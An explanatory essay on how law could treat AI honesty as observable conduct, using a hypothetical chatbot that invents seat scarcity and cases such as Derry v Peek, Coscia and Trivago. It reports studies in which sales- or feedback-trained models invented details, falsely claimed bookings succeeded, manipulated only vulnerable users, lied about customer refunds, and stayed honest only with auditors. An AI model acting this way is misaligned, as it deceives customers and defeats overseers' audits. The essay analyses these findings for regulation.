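# How law can specify and regulate honesty in AI systems as observable conduct

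## What does it mean to require honesty of an AI system?

The regulation of honesty in AI systems covers false, misleading and manipulative output from software such as chatbots. It grows out of older rules on fraud, false advertising and misrepresentation, which courts and legislatures wrote with human speakers and companies in mind. These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because its output can mislead a customer, yet nobody can say with confidence whether it believes or intends anything. A legislature's ability to require honesty of such a system therefore depends largely on whether it can define honesty as conduct that a court or regulator can observe.

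In a hypothetical case, a concert-ticket seller (the deployer) runs a chatbot on its website, using a model trained by a software company (the developer). During training, the developer rewarded the model whenever a conversation ended in a sale. The chatbot can look up how many seats remain for each concert. When a customer hesitates, it writes that two seats remain, although the lookup shows forty. Customers who buy without hesitating get the right number. No engineer programmed the false statement, no manager asked for it, and the seller's written instructions to the chatbot do not mention scarcity.

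### Five traits that come apart

The claim about two seats is wrong in several ways, which small changes to the facts can separate. Suppose the lookup is out of date and shows two seats when there are forty, and the chatbot repeats that figure. It has failed at truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes, but not at honesty, which means not asserting what one believes false and not trying to create false beliefs. A human clerk reading from the same screen would have made a sincere error. Now suppose the lookup shows forty and the chatbot writes "two", but a tour operator bought the other thirty-eight a minute earlier. The sentence is true by luck, but a clerk who wrote it would still have been dishonest.

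*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines this difference formally. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true, and honest if it states S only if it believes S. To check truthfulness, an examiner compares S with the world, which here means the seating plan. To check honesty, the examiner has to find out what the system believes. The paper's definition of honesty is narrower than the one above because it covers only assertions, not other attempts to mislead.

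That omission matters when the chatbot writes "only two seats left in row F" while thirty-eight other seats are empty elsewhere in the hall. The sentence is true, but a customer who thinks it describes the whole concert will still hurry to buy. This is deception in the sense of causing someone to hold a false belief. Some laws and authors also require that the speaker intended to cause that belief, so the clerk with the outdated screen deceives customers only under the wider definition.

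A sample conversation in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) follows the same pattern as the row F case. A simulated support agent had the true specifications of a laptop. It avoided direct answers about the touchscreen and portability and used vague promotional language that implied the laptop suited the buyer. The conversation scored zero on two measures of false claims. It scored 0.6, which the researchers count as high, on a third measure that compares what the buyer came to believe with the actual specifications.

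Flattery can work without creating a false belief about the goods. The chatbot might tell a wavering customer that someone with her ear for music belongs in the front stalls. If the compliment works by making refusal feel like an admission of poor taste, it is manipulation, which means influencing a choice by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, with or without false statements. The line between manipulation and ordinary salesmanship is blurry. In a test conversation from *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of selling skill, a sales assistant follows up with a reluctant customer by mentioning a limited-time discount, then other customers who ended up happy, then limited stock, until the simulated customer asks it to stop. Nothing in the conversation shows that the claim about stock was false. Someone checking only for false statements would find little to object to, so any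 complaint would have to be about the pressure.

Cooperativeness means acting in good faith with a particular party, such as a user, an overseer or an authority, and the term means little unless that party is named. The ticket chatbot increases the seller's sales while cheating the seller's customers. Conversely, a chatbot could make no false statements and still refuse to tell an inspector how many seats are left.

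### How training produces a tendency that no one wrote down

A conventional program misstates seat numbers because a programmer wrote a faulty or dishonest line. A learned system's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from lines a programmer wrote. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs score well on whatever the developer measures.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a simple version of this process on two small open models. Each model wrote competing sales pitches from a product description. Another language model played customers with twenty different personas, who chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to make the majority's choice more probable. This training minimises the average of −log π(m | a), where a is the product description, m is the winning pitch, and π(m | a) is the probability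 that the model writes m given a. No term in this expression measures whether m is true. If invented details win slightly more often than accurate ones, training gradually makes the model more likely to invent details.

The drift was small. With whichever of the two training methods had the larger effect on each model, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.60% in the other. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is the relative increase in the second model. These increases occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

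An older experiment is the closest to the ticket case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The model had been safety-trained and was almost entirely well behaved at the start, but the harmful habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

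Other work suggests that this is not limited to one set-up. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents optimised for payoff in price negotiations came to threaten price rises after five rounds and to make false claims about demand. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes a milder case in which a developer who trains a chatbot to say what users approve of can unintentionally teach it to pander to their opinions. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy.

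Simulated customers may make matters worse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares real and simulated customers at 595 points in sales conversations. After the seller pushed to close, 18.9% of the real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of the simulated ones. The difference is barely statistically significant, but a developer who trained on such simulated customers would reward pressure that real customers resist more often.

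Sales rewards do not always produce lies, though. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a deployed sales agent whose training resembles the ticket chatbot's. Javo learned from 190,000 pairs of seller messages, in which the preferred message had preceded progress towards a sale, and from 34,000 examples of constraints, such as making no claim that the catalogue does not support. It also ran with instructions and filters against false scarcity. Human auditors found prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of its messages, against 0.05% for a general-purpose model in the same set-up. On a sales benchmark, the agent scored 7.01 out of 10 with the constraint examples and 7.13 without them, a difference within the margin of error. These figures deserve caution, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and claims no independent review. They do suggest that a developer can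 train for sales and guard against false scarcity with little loss of sales performance.

### Why a record of conduct does not settle a disposition

In training, the ticket chatbot acquired a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones that nobody has yet observed. Just as a wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it, the chatbot has a tendency to invent scarcity when a customer hesitates, even on a day when no customer does. An auditor who posed as a decisive buyer a thousand times would get a correct seat count every time and so would not detect the tendency.

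Training can make a tendency this selective without anyone planning it. Williams and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gives therapy-style advice, in a setting where only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

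Even a large, honest audit gives little information about rare conduct. Javo's conversations had a median of eight messages, about half of them from the agent. At that length, conduct that occurs in 0.01% of the agent's messages would appear about once in the 2,000 conversations that auditors sampled at random, and about 180 times across all 452,000 visitors who talked to the agent. An estimate based on about one message could easily be several times too low.

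An account of a model's disposition to be honest or dishonest also has to name the circumstances, or it will tell a regulator very little. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents. It first checked, with a neutral question, that each model could state what the customer was owed, then gave the model a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. On average the models made false statements in about a quarter of these cases. Several never did, and one did so more than half the time. When the instructions told the models outright to deny the claim and invent an explanation, the average rose to about 69%. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from 9% to 88% with the most distrustful simulated customers.

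The team also tried to strengthen the habit by training models on rewards that favoured the company, and found no increase in lying beyond noise. The experiment covered only a few open models and modest training runs, but it counts against any simple rule that commercial rewards make models lie more. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the particular system, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful behaviour.

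### What a legal rule consists of

Lawyers break a rule into elements, the facts that must all be present for someone to be liable. A typical rule against misrepresentation might require a statement, its falsity, its materiality (it was likely to affect the listener's decision) and a loss that followed. Many rules also require a particular state of mind, called the mental element. A rule with a mental element is an intent-based standard, even if knowledge or recklessness satisfies it. A conduct-based standard judges what someone said or did, or its likely effect, regardless of what anyone intended.

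The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, ranks four mental elements, and the managers of the ticket company could fall under any of them. They act with purpose if they keep the chatbot running in order to make customers believe that seats are scarce. They act with knowledge if they have read the transcripts and are practically certain that customers are being misled, even if misleading them is not the goal. They are reckless if an engineer has warned them of a serious risk of false seat counts and they go ahead without checking. They are negligent if they never thought of the danger but a reasonably careful seller would have noticed it. Negligence is hardly a state of mind, since it is judged by comparing what people did with what careful people would have done.

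Strict liability removes the mental element. The ticket seller would then be liable for the false count even if it had tested the chatbot with great care. The customer would still have to prove the other elements, and the seller could still argue that only two seats were in fact left or that the number did not affect the purchase.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a person who sues must usually show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature can shift the burden, for example by requiring a seller to prove that every scarcity claim is accurate. A missing seat record would then weaken the seller's case rather than the customer's.

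At present all these duties fall on developers and deployers. A model has no property to pay a fine with, and the law does not treat it as a person that can owe a duty. Evans and colleagues point out that companies lie less partly because an employee who lies may be personally liable, and that this check is missing when software makes the statement. They would hold the developer responsible for building a system that does not reliably aim at truth, or the party directing the system for causing it to say false things. They would probably punish no one if the system relied on bad information from elsewhere that it could not have detected, as with the outdated seat lookup.

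### The difficulty with inner traits and with outputs

If a statute said only that an AI system must be honest, a regulator trying to prove a breach would have to show that the ticket chatbot believed more than two seats remained. The lookup returned forty, but a number in a model's input is not obviously a belief, and in many cases there is no lookup. Song and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. They describe honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot do this, meaning that nobody has specified what an examiner would measure.

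A duty of honesty could also create bad incentives. Evans and colleagues warn that a developer could evade it by building a system so opaque that no one can tell what it believes. Training that rewarded both honesty and false statements might produce a model that believes the falsehoods, a failure they call strategic delusion. A ticket-selling model that came to represent the hall as nearly full whenever a customer hesitated would pass the test, but the customer would be no better off. The seller could also have one component read the seat count and another, which never receives it, write the sales message, so that no part of the system would assert anything it believed false.

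Better evidence of a model's internal workings may not close the gap. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two families of open models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Deceptive-looking outputs sometimes appeared without the mechanism that would make them deceptive. In other tests, what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive output. Shkolnikov argues that even this would not establish that the model was an agent in the deception. A claimant could therefore prove a good deal about a model's internal mechanisms and still not prove a mental element written for people.

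One way around the problem is to define lying without reference to belief. Evans and colleagues call an AI statement a lie if it is false and was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. The two-seat claim fits this definition, at least if the seller's benefit counts as the speaker's. The evidence would be in reward records and transcripts.

A rule that covers only outputs is even simpler, since the seating plan proves that "two seats remain" is false. But it applies only after someone has received the false statement, and a customer who bought in a hurry seldom goes back to count the empty seats. Meanwhile, a chatbot that gives correct numbers to inspectors and decisive buyers builds up a mostly clean record. A concert ticket seller can refund the money, but where the first serious falsehood could do damage that no refund repairs, a regulator needs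 to know beforehand whether the system is disposed to deceive. A clean record of outputs cannot establish that.

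## When does the law ask what a speaker knew or intended, and how is that proved?

Several of the oldest rules against lying depend on what the speaker knew or intended, even though judges and jurors cannot see into human minds either. In English and American law, these include the rules on the civil wrong of deceit, the crime of perjury and, in the United States, defamation of public officials. They require different states of mind, so a misleading sentence can break one without breaking another.

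### Deceit

A person who loses money by relying on a fraudulent statement can sue the speaker for deceit. In the leading case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tram company's prospectus told investors that it had the right to run its trams on steam instead of horses. But the right depended on approval from the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares on the strength of the prospectus, sued the directors. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled for the directors because they had honestly believed that approval would come.

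Under the test in Lord Herschell's speech in *Derry v Peek*, a claimant proves fraud by showing that the speaker made a false statement knowing it was false, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it was true. He treated the last as an example of the second, since someone who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. A belief the speaker really held defeats the claim, even if it was unreasonable. Recklessness here is narrower than in the Model Penal Code. A manager who thinks the chatbot's seat counts are probably right, but knows of a serious risk that they are not, may be reckless under the Code and still escape liability for deceit.

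The claimant has to prove more than what the speaker knew and intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives a four-part list from Viscount Maugham, an English judge. The claimant must show that the defendant made a statement of fact, knew that it was false and intended the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did act on it and suffered a loss as a result. The intention need not be the speaker's goal. On one reading of the cases, it is enough that the speaker knows the listener will almost certainly act on the statement. In the tram case, Lord Halsbury used an old formula to say that there is no claim for "fraud without damage or damage without fraud".

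Parliament soon passed the Directors Liability Act 1890 to address the gap the decision had left where directors were careless but honest. The test for deceit remained in place. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, a case summary updated in March 2026, describes the decision as good law and the foundation of the English law of deceit.

### Perjury and the literally true answer

Perjury is lying under oath, and its mental element is narrow. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, the owner of a film production company, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had any, Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal Swiss account for more than five years, and his answer suggested that he had not.

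In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court reversed Bronston's conviction, holding that the federal perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true but unresponsive, even if the witness intended to mislead. The justices reasoned that a lawyer who gets an evasive answer can notice the evasion and ask again. It follows, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual on perjury cases, that juries must decide whether the witness believed the answer and need not ask whether he meant to mislead. The perjury standard is therefore close to the formal definition of honesty in *Truthful AI*, which covers only assertions.

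"Only two seats left in row F" would pass this test, but the Court's reason for accepting such answers does not fit a ticket sale. Bronston faced a trained questioner who could press him under oath, whereas a customer has no particular reason to suspect that the rest of the hall is empty. A legislature that took its definition of lying from perjury law would adopt a leniency designed for courtrooms.

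### Defamation and actual malice

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A city official in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel over a full-page advertisement that the *New York Times* ran in 1960. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an official who sues over such a statement must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or acted in reckless disregard of whether it was true. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. Proving a factual error is not enough, even if the error harms the official's reputation.

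This mental element serves a different purpose from the one in deceit, where the speaker's disbelief is a large part of what makes the statement wrongful. A newspaper that prints a damaging falsehood about an official harms him whatever its editors believed, but the Court denied him damages for an honest mistake to protect people who criticise the government.

### Why these rules depend on a state of mind

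The most familiar reason for asking what a speaker knew or intended is to assign blame. A person who kills on purpose commits murder, while one who kills through recklessness may be guilty only of manslaughter. The law grades deception in a similar way. In a fraud case, courts can award punitive damages beyond the claimant's actual loss, and a criminal conviction can mean prison, which few people would want for a clerk who misread a seating plan.

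Another reason to ask what a speaker knew or intended is that honest speakers may otherwise keep quiet. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, which the US Constitution does not protect as free speech. Colorado's courts had upheld Billy Counterman's stalking conviction by asking how a reasonable person would understand his messages. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that under such a test a speaker may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats" because he misjudges where the legal line lies, fears that a court will misjudge it, or fears the legal costs. The majority therefore required proof that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening his words were.

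The Court settled on recklessness, which here means consciously disregarding a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat. Justice Kagan acknowledged that a stricter requirement would protect speech better and a looser one would protect victims better. Justice Barrett dissented because she thought the majority had given threats preferential treatment without justification, according to the ABA Journal.

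The argument about silenced speakers changes when the speaker is a chatbot, because legal costs deter the company that runs it rather than the software. A company that faced damages for every honest error could make its chatbot refuse questions or add so many warnings that the answers are hard to find. How much useful speech this would suppress depends on the subject. A ticket seller can report the correct seat count from its own database at almost no risk. A chatbot that answers questions about a politician's past has no such database, so a rule that ignored what the speaker knew or intended would probably make it say much less.

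Intent can also distinguish unlawful conduct from lawful conduct that looks the same. Ashton cites the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who describes offences that depend on the person's reason for acting. For example, failing to deliver promised goods is a breach of contract, but it may be fraud if the person never meant to deliver them. The promise is worded the same way in both cases, so a court cannot tell them apart from the words alone.

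### How courts infer what they cannot see

In an English murder case that Ashton quotes, the trial judge told jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind". They had to work from what the defendant did and said, and from the surrounding circumstances. Courts call this circumstantial evidence.

Suppose a human clerk had told a customer that two seats remained. If his screen showed forty, he had access to the truth. If he earned a commission on each sale, he had a motive. An email in which he recommended the trick to a colleague would be stronger evidence. A log of his calls might show that he gave the correct number to customers who had already decided to buy and a false one to those who hesitated. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation on its own, since clerks sometimes misread screens and wanting a commission is normal. But misreading the screen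 would not explain errors made only with hesitant customers, and a jury that heard all the evidence together could reasonably conclude that he lied.

A denial does not prevent this inference. Lord Herschell wrote that a man does not prove he believed his statement merely by saying so. His grounds for the belief may be so thin that nobody could accept that he held it. Carelessness can thus be evidence of fraud, but a jury that finds the defendant careless and sincere must still acquit him of fraud. English law nearly abandoned this distinction in murder cases in 1960, when the House of Lords treated the natural consequences of an act as intended, whatever the accused had foreseen. The test soon reverted to what he himself foresaw. In practice the two approaches tend to give the same result, because the more obvious a consequence is, the harder it is to believe that someone failed to foresee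 it.

A good motive does not cancel an intention. In another English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. The bribe was his means of exposing corruption. By the same reasoning, a clerk who wants only to make a sale still intends to mislead the customer if he misleads her to make it.

### The spoofing case against Michael Coscia

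*Spoofing* is the offence of placing orders on a market with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade on them. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a jury could find this intent behind orders that a computer had placed. Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, for about ten weeks in 2011. His programs placed a small order he wanted to complete and, on the opposite side of the market, much larger orders that moved the price towards it.

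One round of copper trading shows how this worked. Coscia offered five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, which made demand look strong, and his five contracts sold. Next he placed an order to buy five contracts at 32,750 and offers to sell 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. The offers made supply look plentiful, the price fell, and he bought his five contracts. The program cancelled the large orders immediately. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and he earned $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times.

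Cancelled orders alone prove little about a trader's intent. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. The prosecution therefore compared his large orders with his small ones. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders accepted 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, they accepted about 52% and 0.5%. A general habit of cancelling would have lowered the rate for both sizes. The Intercontinental Exchange's director of compliance testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with a single cancellation rate.

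Other comparisons also suggested that Coscia intended to cancel his large orders. Only 0.57% of them stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. He accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during the two months he used the software there.

A nervous trader could still have an innocent reason to withdraw large orders quickly, because they put more money at risk, up to $50 million at times in Coscia's case. Coscia said something like this at trial. He also argued that his orders were real because anyone fast enough could have traded against them, and some people did.

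The evidence about the program's design made his explanation hard to believe. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders if any of three things happened: a short time passed, usually measured in milliseconds; another trader accepted part of a large order; or the small orders traded completely. A trader who wants to sell fifty contracts does not normally withdraw the offer because somebody has bought five of them. The third condition suggests that the large orders were there to help the small ones trade. When regulators asked Coscia why the program protected only the large orders from trading, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

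The judges held that these conditions clearly indicated an intent to cancel. They distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful ones such as fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless someone fills them immediately. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will trade, whereas Coscia planned from the start to avoid trading on his large orders. The judges also upheld his conviction for commodities fraud, for which the jury needed to find only a plan to cheat someone, not a false statement. Fraud law can therefore cover the kind of misleading impression that perjury law did not cover in Bronston's case.

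The jury had convicted Coscia on all counts, and he received three years in prison. On appeal the judges asked only whether a rational jury could have found intent beyond reasonable doubt, and they stressed that no single piece of evidence necessarily established it. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* observes that the court relied heavily on the cancellation statistics, while Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that at the hearing Judge Ripple, who wrote the opinion, pointed to Park's testimony as critical. The decision does not settle whether the statistics would have been enough without Park's testimony, but it hints that they might not have been. In an earlier case, another court had refused to infer from later cancellations that a trader never meant the orders to be filled. The judges thought that case was not a good comparison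 with Coscia's, partly because nobody in it had developed a program for the purpose.

### What a learned program would leave out

Park could testify because Coscia had asked him for a particular kind of program. Park turned Coscia's description into rules and could explain the purpose of each rule to a jury. The program did what Park expected, so its conduct was good evidence of Coscia's plan.

Suppose instead that Coscia had asked for a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only reward. It might have learned to place large, short-lived orders because they helped its small orders trade at better prices. His fill rates, including the 0.08%, could have been the same. But Park would have testified that Coscia asked for profit, as any trader would. An expert who examined the software would have found no written rule for cancelling a partly filled order. The prosecution would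 have had only the trading statistics and any evidence of what Coscia found out later.

This gap is especially serious for spoofing, because the intent to cancel the order is part of the offence. If no person had that intent, and the law does not attribute it to the program, nobody has spoofed, even though other traders have lost as much money as if someone had. A rule against conduct that distorts prices, whatever its purpose, would avoid the problem.

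Training records could replace some of the missing evidence. Ashton notes that investigators can inspect an algorithm in a way that they cannot inspect a mind, but also that many learned programs make no explicit prediction of what their actions will cause. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) discuss such programs, which learn which actions earn rewards without building a model of the world. They argue that such a program can count as acting intentionally only when considered together with the environment that trained it, and that it cannot explain its own actions. Whether a court should accept this kind of intent is a separate question from what the people behind the program intended. Training records would help with the second question by showing what the developer rewarded, but a reward for completed sales, for example, is as consistent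 with ordinary commercial ambition as with a plan to cheat customers.

What people learn after training is often better evidence. An engineer may have seen false statements in test conversations, or a manager may have ignored a customer's complaint. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a manager cannot always protect himself by refusing to read the transcripts. But this evidence helps only with later statements, and only if somebody had reason to be suspicious.

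### Deceit and the ticket chatbot

In the ticket case, a claim in deceit against the seller would probably fail on the mental element. "Two seats remain" is a false statement of fact. The customer hurries to buy because of it, and she suffers a loss if she pays more than the ticket is worth to her. The seller's managers also meant customers to act on what the chatbot told them. But no manager knew that the number was false, and those who thought about it assumed that the chatbot repeated the figure from the lookup. Their position is much like that of the tram company's directors. Their failure to test the chatbot may have been careless, and a court could take it as some evidence that they did not care about the truth, but carelessness is not itself fraud. The number forty in the database does not help the customer, because no person read it and then told her something else. She could win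 if she showed that, when she bought her ticket, someone responsible for the chatbot already knew about the false counts or had stopped caring whether they were true.

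## When does the law judge misleading conduct without asking about intent?

Deceit is one of the hardest claims to prove about a misleading statement. Other rules on contracts, advertising and financial markets depend on what a statement conveyed or its likely effect, whatever the speaker believed. Under these rules, the misled ticket buyer would not have to show what the seller's managers knew about the false seat counts.

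### Contracts and outward expression

Contract law has long judged people by what their words reasonably convey. In December 1952, A. H. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his Virginia farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000. The two men had been drinking in a bar, and the agreement was one sentence on the back of a receipt. According to H2O, an open casebook project, Zehmer meant it as a joke but did not let Lucy know. Lucy hired a lawyer to check the title and sued for the land when Zehmer refused to sell.

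In *W. O. Lucy and J. C. Lucy v. A. H. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed a trial court's ruling against Lucy and ordered the sale. The judges looked to Zehmer's "outward expression" rather than his "secret and unexpressed intention". Under this approach, called the objective theory of contract, courts ask what the listener knew and had reason to believe instead of what the speaker privately meant. Lucy believed that the deal was serious, and the judges thought he had good reason to. According to the rule that Casebriefs, a student guide, takes from the case, Zehmer's hidden intention would have counted if Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking.

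The objective theory alone would not help the ticket buyer, because a seat count is not a promise. But consumer law also starts from what a reasonable listener would understand.

### The American deception test

The Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, explained what it considers deceptive in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A "representation, omission or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" and is material, meaning "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision". The FTC (2016) restated this test in a policy on advertising.

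The agency does not have to find a customer who believed the claim. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The seller is not liable for every foolish reading, and the statement gives the example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most customers do not share it, and a practice that misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive.

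Evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, still makes the FTC's case easier, though the agency can win without it. The FTC presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known that it was false.

Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement. Until then, according to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, the agency had needed to show only a "capacity to deceive". Critics complained that it would be harder to prove that a practice was likely to deceive reasonable people, and that the law was supposed to protect credulous people too.

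### The European average consumer

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) uses a similar test. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer", even when every fact is correct. The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision he would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts can order a trader to stop without proof of "intention or negligence".

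The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, and some entries refer to the trader's purpose. One covers false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, made "in order to elicit an immediate decision". Another covers inaccurate information about market conditions or the availability of a product, given "with the intention of inducing" the consumer to buy on worse terms than normal. These entries are the closest to the ticket chatbot's claim, but a regulator would probably do better to rely on the general test, which does not mention purpose.

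### Careless statements

The directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability because honest carelessness is not fraud. But in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who carelessly gives information can owe damages to someone who reasonably relies on it, if the speaker has in effect taken responsibility for its accuracy. American courts recognise a similar claim, called negligent misrepresentation, against people who supply false information in the course of business without "reasonable care or competence".

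England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 goes further when a false statement leads the listener into a contract with the speaker. The speaker must pay damages unless he proves that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), a manager told a customer that his company's barges could carry 1,600 tonnes. He was relying on his memory of an incorrect figure in Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work. The barges' own documents, which he had seen, gave a much lower capacity. A majority of the Court of Appeal held the company liable because it had not proved that the manager had reasonable grounds for preferring the register.

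Suppose a firm bought a block of concert tickets for its staff after the chatbot claimed that seats were nearly gone. The seller would have to justify believing this when its own database showed otherwise. If the database was out of date, but the seller had taken reasonable care to keep it current, the seller would have a much better defence.

### Misleading signals in financial markets

American prosecutors had to prove that Michael Coscia intended to cancel his large orders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, does not require that intent in its basic definition of market manipulation. As adopted, *Article 12 Market manipulation* covers any order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about the supply, demand or price of a financial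 instrument. A program that had learned by trial and error to place large, short-lived orders could meet this definition even if nobody had planned for it to do so.

The trader can avoid liability by showing that he had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Purpose is still relevant, but the trader has to prove it. Annex I of the Regulation also lists warning signs for investigators and states that they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. This protects ordinary traders, who routinely cancel orders. A companion directive requires EU states to criminalise manipulation, but only in serious cases where someone acted intentionally.

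### Trivago's hotel rankings

A dispute over hotel prices in Australia shows how a court can apply a conduct-based rule to an algorithm. Trivago's website compares hotel prices from online booking sites. Its Australian television advertisements promised an "ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website showed one offer in large green type surrounded by white space, often below a higher price in red. Other offers appeared in smaller type or behind a button marked "More Deals". Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers and competed by bidding to pay more per click.

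The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago under section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, which bans conduct in trade or commerce that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive". In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia first asked what the website conveyed to an ordinary, reasonable person booking a room. He found that the prominence of the offer shown in green implied that it was the cheapest for that hotel or was more attractive in some other way, and that the price shown in red implied a saving on the same category of room. He then asked whether these implications were true. Trivago admitted that the red price was sometimes for a more expensive category of room.

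The claim about the green offer was harder to check. Trivago's algorithm gave each offer a score and displayed the highest-scoring one in green. It filtered out offers whose payment per click fell below a minimum. Two computer scientists analysed data from three dates and four cities and disagreed about what drove the ranking. Mr Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a separate model to predict which offer would appear in green. Payment per click had a relative importance of 52.9% to 59.2% in this model, while price had at most 1%. Professor Parkes, for Trivago, varied the inputs to the actual algorithm and recorded how the green offer changed. His method ranked price first, at 45.5% to 60.0%, and payment per click second, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

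Parkes explained the difference between the methods with apartments in his neighbourhood. They all rent for about the same amount, because nobody visits an overpriced one. Someone who studied only those apartments would conclude that natural light matters more than rent. Justice Moshinsky did not choose between the methods, because they addressed different questions and the payment was very significant even on Trivago's evidence.

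The experts agreed on the most important figure, that the green offer was more expensive than another available offer in 66.8% of listings. The gap was often small. In 63.1% of listings the green offer was the cheapest or within 1% of the cheapest price, and in about 11% it was more than 10% more expensive. The comparison also included offers that the algorithm had filtered out, so users could not have seen some of the cheaper prices. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it had a higher payment per click than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

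Trivago replied that booking sites would bid more for clicks on better offers, so the payments were a sign of quality. Justice Moshinsky rejected this because the experts had no information about how booking sites chose their bids, and because the algorithm did not factor in features such as free breakfast. He was also not persuaded by explanations that appeared when a user moved the cursor over part of the page. Many users might never see them, and the phrase "compensation paid by the booking site" did not make clear how much the payments affected the ranking.

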